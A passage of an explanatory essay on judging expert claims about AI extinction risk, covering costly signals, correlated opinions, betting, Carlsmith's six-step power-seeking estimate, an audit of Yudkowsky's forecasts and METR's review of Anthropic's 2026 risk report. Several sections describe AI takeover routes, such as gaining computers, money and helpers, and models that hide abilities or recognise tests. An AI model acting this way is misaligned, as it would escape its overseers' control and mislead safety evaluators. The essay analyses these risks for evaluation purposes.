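A statement against the speaker's own interest is also harder to dismiss. American courts sometimes accept second-hand reports of such statements, which they would otherwise exclude, on the theory that people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. In a small example, an *AI 2027* co-author acknowledged that AI propaganda had been less effective than feared. But the listener has to know what the speaker's interest is. When an AI company calls its product dangerous, the warning could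 hurt the company by bringing regulation or help it by attracting investors.

### What Kokotajlo's refusal showed

Giving up something valuable is a costly signal, an action that a person who didn't believe the claim would be unlikely to take. Kokotajlo's refusal to promise not to criticise OpenAI is an example. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in a report quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, wrote that the company's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticising it and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all the shares they had already earned.

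In a thread that the LessWrong user simeon_c started about him, Kokotajlo estimated that his shares made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) reported that they were worth about $2 million. If so, losing them would have left the family with about $350,000 at most.

In the end he kept his shares. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company told former employees it had not cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not, whether or not they had signed. That doesn't weaken the signal much, because the signal depends on what he expected to lose when he refused.

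Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence that he cared about being free to criticise OpenAI, but it is less clear why. He wrote in the thread that he wanted to keep that freedom but wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 80%, and that belief could explain the refusal, but so could distrust of the company's leaders or a principled objection to silencing employees.

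Rewards can make a sacrifice smaller than it looks. simeon_c began the thread by suggesting that funders of AI safety work give Kokotajlo money or social recognition, partly to encourage others. Another participant thought that signing such an agreement should probably disqualify people from leading roles in AI safety, which would make refusing to sign good for a career in the field. There is no sign that Kokotajlo counted on any of this. But if people came to expect compensation, and the chance of someone speaking out about an imaginary danger rose from 0.05 to 0.25, a warning would raise the listener's belief in the danger from 5% to only about 10%, instead of 34%.

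Even a sacrifice that nobody rewards shows only that the speaker is sincere, not that the claim is true. The 34% assumes that the speaker is ten times as likely to make the sacrifice when the danger is real, which the sacrifice itself can't establish. If the speaker would believe in an imaginary danger as readily as a real one, and give up a fortune over either, the listener's estimate stays at 5%. Some of Harold Camping's followers spent their savings advertising his date for the end of the world. Coxon's decision to forfeit his shares is likewise little evidence that he is right.

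Checking accuracy takes a different kind of evidence, such as the graded predictions of *AI 2027*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists the prediction about public attention to AI as the scenario's biggest error, because the survey chosen to measure that attention had shown no increase. The scenario's overall record is a fair reason to take Kokotajlo's views on the pace of AI seriously, but it doesn't test the 80% figure.

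### Choosing between experts

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when experts disagree:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- other people's appraisals of the experts, including their credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past records

Laypeople often can't check an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks they can notice when one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. They can ask someone who expects extinction how AI would reach people in remote places, and someone who sees no danger how people would stay in charge of machines that outperform them at nearly all mental work. A person who keeps changing the subject probably has no good answer. Goldman warns against being impressed by quick, smooth replies, though, and a podcast guest who has given the same interview many times will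 sound fluent on either side.

Credentials partly reflect agreement, because the people who award them look for mastery of what they consider important. A doctorate in machine learning shows that the examiners were satisfied with the candidate's work in the field. A job at an AI safety organisation probably shows, among other things, that the employee takes the danger from AI seriously.

If only one of two experts has a clear reason to mislead, and the listener knows nothing else about them, Goldman advises trusting the other. This seldom helps with AI, where nearly everyone has something to gain. Goldman worries more about biases that affect a whole field, because colleagues who share a bias will confirm one another's mistakes. For example, researchers may exaggerate their evidence to outsiders to win funding. A field that depends on grants for preventing catastrophe has that incentive,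 as does one that depends on money from companies hoping to profit from AI.

Goldman thinks a speaker's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. In 2001, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. People can often check forecasts of AI's abilities in this way within a few years, but they can't do the same with forecasts of extinction. Goldman adds that a right answer is more impressive when there were many possible answers. It is much harder to guess dozens of dates and quantities correctly than to guess that AI will progress "fast".

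*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that laypeople can reliably reach better-supported judgements by assessing experts in this way. This doubt is most serious for predictions of extinction, where the best kind of evidence is missing. But a listener who can't tell whether to trust an expert who says 10% or one who says 0.1% doesn't have to choose between them. They can settle on a number in between and remain unsure.

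### When agreement adds little

Counting experts is misleading if they copied one another. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's word. When two people agree, the combined likelihood ratio is

ratio for the first person × (chance that the second agrees if the claim is true ÷ chance that the second agrees if it is false),

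where both chances assume that the first person believes the claim. Followers agree whether the claim is true or false, so the part in brackets is 1.

Suppose five people warn of a danger, and each warning alone has a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning it is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. If the five formed their views independently, the combined ratio is 3⁵, or 243, and a listener who gave the danger a 5% chance of being real should raise that to 93%. If four of them copied the first whether or not the danger was real, the listener should raise it only to 14%. If each of those four was slightly more likely to agree when the danger was real, with a ratio of 1.2, the listener should raise it to about 25%.

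AI experts' views are probably partly independent and partly copied from one another. One of the independent experts Alexander cites is Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit. Christiano later estimated a 50% chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. He doesn't have an AI company's reasons to say this. But in the 2017 interview Alexander quotes, Amodei said that OpenAI's safety team so far consisted of himself and Christiano, and that they had written a paper together. Christiano's concern is therefore weaker support for Amodei's than a stranger's would be.

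The same discount applies to people who play down the danger. The superforecasters in the XPT were good at predicting one another's answers, and those who relied on the same base rates could all be wrong if the past is a poor guide to AI. Investors who dismiss the danger may have put money into the same companies, and some commentators who call language models a dead end may just be repeating Marcus or LeCun.

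People who know each other can still add evidence if they check each other's reasoning. Goldman explains that this depends on whether the second person would have noticed a mistake the first one missed. A colleague who looked hard for flaws in an argument about AI and found none adds evidence that a colleague who simply agreed does not. For the same reason, a small group of careful, independent people can provide stronger evidence than a larger group that follows a few leaders.

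### Explaining opponents away

In 1941 the novelist C. S. Lewis gave the name Bulverism to the habit of assuming that someone is wrong, without first showing it, and then explaining how they came to be so silly. Ng slips into this in his letter in The Batch. He begins by asking why well-informed people worry about "unrealistic dangers", which treats the main question as settled, and then offers several explanations. To his credit, he adds that arguments about substance "ultimately carry the most weight" and says that he usually sticks to those.

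People can find a psychological explanation for any opinion. Someone who predicts catastrophe may want to feel important, and someone who dismisses the prediction may be afraid to look foolish or unable to face bad news. If such an explanation would fit a person who was right as well as a person who was wrong, it is not evidence for or against the claim (its likelihood ratio is 1).

Another problem with accusing an opponent of the Dunning-Kruger effect is that they can't easily answer, because defending themselves confidently looks like another symptom. Even if the accusation is correct, it only shows that their opinion alone is no evidence for the claim, so the listener is left with whatever they believed before. The listener can't conclude that the opposite is true, because ignorant people aren't reliably wrong.

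People who dismiss a claim because of what they assume about the speaker lose a chance to learn from it. Anyone who attributed forecasts of rapid AI progress to ignorance in 2022 would have ignored the people who turned out to be more accurate about AI's progress in mathematics and language. So far, it would also have been a mistake to dismiss doubts about imminent mass unemployment as denial.

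## How can a reader tell a reasoned estimate from fear or promotion?

Someone who has worked out an estimate can usually explain how they reached it. Someone who is merely frightened, or has something to sell, may name the same number but often can't explain it. Seven questions help to tell them apart, and they apply equally to people who say there is no danger:

- What will happen, by when, and how likely is it?
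- What steps would lead to it?
- How often have similar things happened, and why should this case be different?
- What evidence would change the speaker's mind?
- How accurate were the speaker's earlier forecasts, and does the speaker admit to revising them?
- What does the speaker stand to gain?
- Would the speaker bet on it?

Readers can score a forecast only if it gives an event, a date and a probability, and all three should come from the same person. Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026) combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's probability, although Hubinger was talking about the next ten years. People can easily invent a probability, though, and a sincere witness may not have one to give.

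When a speaker sets out the steps in a prediction, a listener can reject one and keep the rest. But a detailed story often sounds more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely.

Readers can use base rates to avoid treating every event as new. In Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits described the 2026 break-ins by AI models as mostly security incidents, which people have decades of practice handling. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, gave a reason to expect worse this time, saying that 10,000 AI agents working together will eventually find a way in. Readers can weigh these arguments against each other, but speakers can choose past cases that suit their conclusion.

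People who say in advance what would change their minds find it harder to explain away evidence against their predictions later. Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone who expects slow progress should reconsider if AI independently completes software projects lasting several weeks or largely automates more than half of AI research. Such signs are easier to find for predictions about AI's abilities than for predictions of extinction.

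A public record shows whether a speaker tends to exaggerate, but newcomers don't have one. Disclosed interests help a listener decide how far to trust the speaker's word, though they don't affect the strength of an argument. A promoter who knew these questions could easily prepare numbers and a story to answer the first two, but would find a long record much harder to fake.

### Why bets on doom work badly

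A bet makes it costly to state a probability one doesn't believe. But people who bet on extinction can't collect if they win, so the doubter usually pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by January 1, 2030.

The bet is in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate has no financial reason to take the bet, however sure they are that humanity will go extinct, because the bank couldn't collect after extinction either.

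Critics sometimes ask why people who fear extinction don't borrow heavily and spend the money. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within 13 years has only a 10% chance of escaping the debt, which would justify paying about 0.8% a year in extra interest. A 90% chance would justify about 19%. Refusing to borrow at 10% interest is therefore some evidence against a person's claim to be nearly certain of extinction, but almost none against a claim to see a 10% chance of it.

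Bets on earlier events, such as the one between MacAskill and Moll on economic growth, avoid most of these problems. But a bet still reveals little about someone's beliefs if the stakes don't matter to them, as $5,000 wouldn't to a billionaire.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives an unusually complete estimate of the probability that AI systems will seek power their makers never meant them to have and permanently take control from humanity by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, split this scenario into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened.

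| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands how to gain power, and beats the best people at tasks such as science or hacking | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
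| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| AI permanently takes power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for his low numbers as well as his high ones. He gave only a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones, partly because training and testing might remove most tendencies to seek power. He also gave only a 40% chance that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of control. He thought there was a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and disempowering everyone. An AI would need computers, money, and people or robots to work for it, and governments might respond to early accidents with bans. He noted that people have already held back from cloning humans and cut back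 nuclear power after accidents.

Readers can replace any of these numbers with their own. Changing both 40% figures to 60% raises the total to 11.6%, while changing both to 20% lowers it to 1.3%. Two people who agree on the other four steps can therefore reach estimates of the risk that differ by a factor of nine.

Someone who thinks the AI advances of 2026 make Carlsmith's first two steps certain would get a risk of 9.9%. Faster progress therefore at most doubles his estimate, unless it also changes the later steps. It might well change them, because he was allowing for about 50 years of research on making AI safe. Someone who expects such systems by 2030 has a reason to raise the first 40%.

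*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims so that it can examine the evidence for some of them. No one could do the same with a bare statement that AI will probably destroy us, because it gives no premises to check.

The result is still sensitive to the value chosen for each step. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022, about a year after publishing the report, he raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which steps he changed. He could have changed each one only slightly, because raising each of the first five by about 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46%, doubles the total.

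Carlsmith also admitted that his wording was too loose for a prediction market, and that he had talked about the subject mainly with people who already worried about it. He wrote that he would be much less worried about the next half-century if any of the steps proved false. If another speaker's p(doom) would stay the same whichever of their premises failed, they did not derive the number from those premises.

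### Two objections to long chains

Yudkowsky objects that splitting an event into many steps makes it look too unlikely, a mistake he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any step a probability above 90%, even when it is nearly certain, and ten steps at 90% multiply to only about 35%.

People may also forget that when one step happens, the next becomes more likely. Suppose there is an even chance that safe AI is hard to build. If it is hard, unsafe systems have an 80% chance of being released and then an 80% chance of doing great damage. If it is easy, both chances are 10%. Each chance averages 45% across the two cases, and multiplying those averages gives about 20%. The correct answer is 32.5%, because the release of an unsafe system is evidence that safety is hard.

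Carlsmith tried to guard against both mistakes. He made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and he repeated the calculation with three steps (65% × 35% × 20%), which gives 4.6%. He acknowledged that the second calculation was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also pointed out that AI could seize power without all six steps happening, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for that.

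Other critics make the opposite complaint, that predictions of doom rely on many assumptions, not all of them stated. Carlsmith agreed that a short argument can leave assumptions unstated and thought it might be useful to split his own into more steps. For example, to take power permanently, an AI might need to get computers, get money, recruit helpers and defeat the people trying to stop it. If it needs all four, Carlsmith's 40% for the whole step implies about 80% for each. A reader who would give each only 50% would get 6% for the step and 0.8% for Carlsmith's total.

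Splitting a step can also raise the estimate. If an AI could take power by any one of three independent routes, each would need only a 16% chance of working to make the step 40% likely. A critic who counts assumptions therefore has to check whether the disaster requires all of them or just one.

Reassuring forecasts can also rest on unstated assumptions. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% may be assuming that companies will notice dangerous behaviour and stop, and that their rivals will stop too.

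### Auditing a forecaster

Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone, and in 2022 he wrote as though human extinction was virtually certain. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022) that Yudkowsky's record did not justify giving this opinion special weight. Garfinkel gave six examples of what he saw as overconfidence or a failure to learn from it.

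The two clearest examples are dated predictions by Yudkowsky. In 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that advanced nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction unless something prevented it. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed people, sometime between 2005 and 2020 and probably around 2008 or 2010.

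The other examples depend more on judgement. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that would rapidly improve itself. Progress since then has relied on enormous amounts of data and computing power. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had treated some early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive despite their important gaps, and had never publicly acknowledged how mixed his record was.

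Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and said he had only skimmed some of the documents. He put the chance that he would need to correct something at about 50%. A list of mistakes can't show how often someone is wrong, because the same five failures could come from eight forecasts or from a hundred. Hanson's record has failures too. In the same debate, he praised an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

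In a fairer audit, the auditors would choose the documents before reading them, record every dated claim, including the correct ones, and give the forecaster a chance to correct mistakes. They would also compare the forecaster with others who answered the same questions.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that people who do original work will always have mixed records, and that many people with clean records have never made a bold claim. He thought Yudkowsky was overconfident but had been better than almost anyone at working out which ideas mattered, and that many people had since moved towards Yudkowsky's views. Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker's probabilities may not be unusually reliable.

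Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, explained why the probabilities matter. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing extinction by an engineered disease will make a difference in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, preventing the disease could make a difference in more than half of futures. A charity choosing between the two causes therefore needs to consider these probabilities as well as which ideas are interesting. Ngo chose to correct Yudkowsky's probabilities for overconfidence before using them.

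The audit is a good reason to discount Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but not to ignore his arguments. Garfinkel himself put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, and called that extremely high.

### Checking a company's reassurance

Reassuring claims need the same scrutiny. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic gave a "low" rating to the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI that acts on goals its makers did not intend. "Low" is as vague as "high", but the argument behind it has eight main claims that a reader can dispute. One is that the models probably aren't hiding strong abilities. The company also listed ways it could be wrong. For example, the models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

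The report includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI. This offers little reassurance, because a model hiding bad intentions would be unlikely to reveal them there.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, had rated a similar risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, notes the change from "very low" to "low" and adds that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its defences against chemical and biological misuse that it had previously missed. The higher rating and the disclosure count in the company's favour, because someone interested only in reassuring people would have avoided both.

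METR, which tests AI systems, checked the misalignment rating. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason for thinking the risk is low becomes weaker as models become more capable.

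The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is higher than "low". If Anthropic's methods would produce a rating of "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is higher, the rating should reduce the reader's estimate only to about 7%.

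Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing. Such a veto makes praise less convincing, because harsher reviews might never appear, and published criticism more convincing. The reviewers had also seen examples missing from the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

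METR had much more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rivals. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Readers of the two studies have to take more on trust than METR did, but they no longer depend on Anthropic's word alone.

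### Four statements compared

The table applies the questions to Amodei's 2025 warning about jobs, Coxon's resignation post, Lewis's description of the existential threat as "nonsense", and the LEAP experts' median estimate. That estimate is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is slow.

| Question | Amodei on jobs | Coxon on extinction | Lewis's dismissal | LEAP's median expert |
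|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event, date, probability | Event and dates, but only "could" | Event and date, but only "could" | No date or probability | All three |
| Steps | Some: AI replaces labour in general, so workers have nowhere to go | Some: companies race to build self-improving AI, but little on how everyone dies | Few | Separates fast and slow progress, but a median has no single argument |
| Base rate | Argues that AI is faster and broader than earlier machines | None | Earlier panics that came to nothing | Varies between experts |
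| What would change the estimate | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The speed of progress by 2030 |
| Record | Changed emphasis in 2026 without giving numbers | No known forecasting record | None offered | Panel began in 2025, so few results yet |
| Interests | Runs an AI company | Gave up unvested Anthropic shares, kept OpenAI equity | None stated | Organisers report who took part and adjust for it |
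| Bet | None offered | None offered | None offered | Accuracy prizes, which can't cover 2100 |

LEAP's estimate does best because researchers designed the survey to produce forecasts that people could check. Its main weakness is that a median has no single line of reasoning behind it for readers to question. A reader who wants to know why the answer is 10% has to go to individual experts, who may have reached similar numbers for incompatible reasons. Carlsmith's estimate is less representative but much easier to dispute.

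Neither Amodei nor Coxon gave a probability. Lewis's statement does worst overall, but he gives a base rate and Coxon doesn't. A reader who compared only their confidence would miss that.

The comparison is a little unfair to Coxon, because a resignation post has less room for argument than a long survey. But a reader can look elsewhere for what the post leaves out. Hubinger gave a probability, and Carlsmith described how AI might take control, although neither was defending exactly Coxon's claim. Similarly, a reader who finds Lewis too brief can turn to the superforecasters' reasons for expecting a low risk.

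An estimate that passes every test can still be wrong. An astrologer could give a 30% chance of a market crash by June, explain which planets would cause it, publish every past forecast and offer to bet. This would help people discover that astrology doesn't work, but it wouldn't make the forecasts more accurate. The estimates from LEAP's experts could likewise be ten times too high or too low.

A warning that fails the tests can still be right. If a ferry passenger smells smoke, the crew should check the engine room, even if the passenger has no probability estimate, base rate or record of detecting fires. But they shouldn't abandon ship on the passenger's word alone. Similarly, a poorly argued warning about AI can justify an inexpensive investigation, even when it would be a bad basis for an expensive policy.
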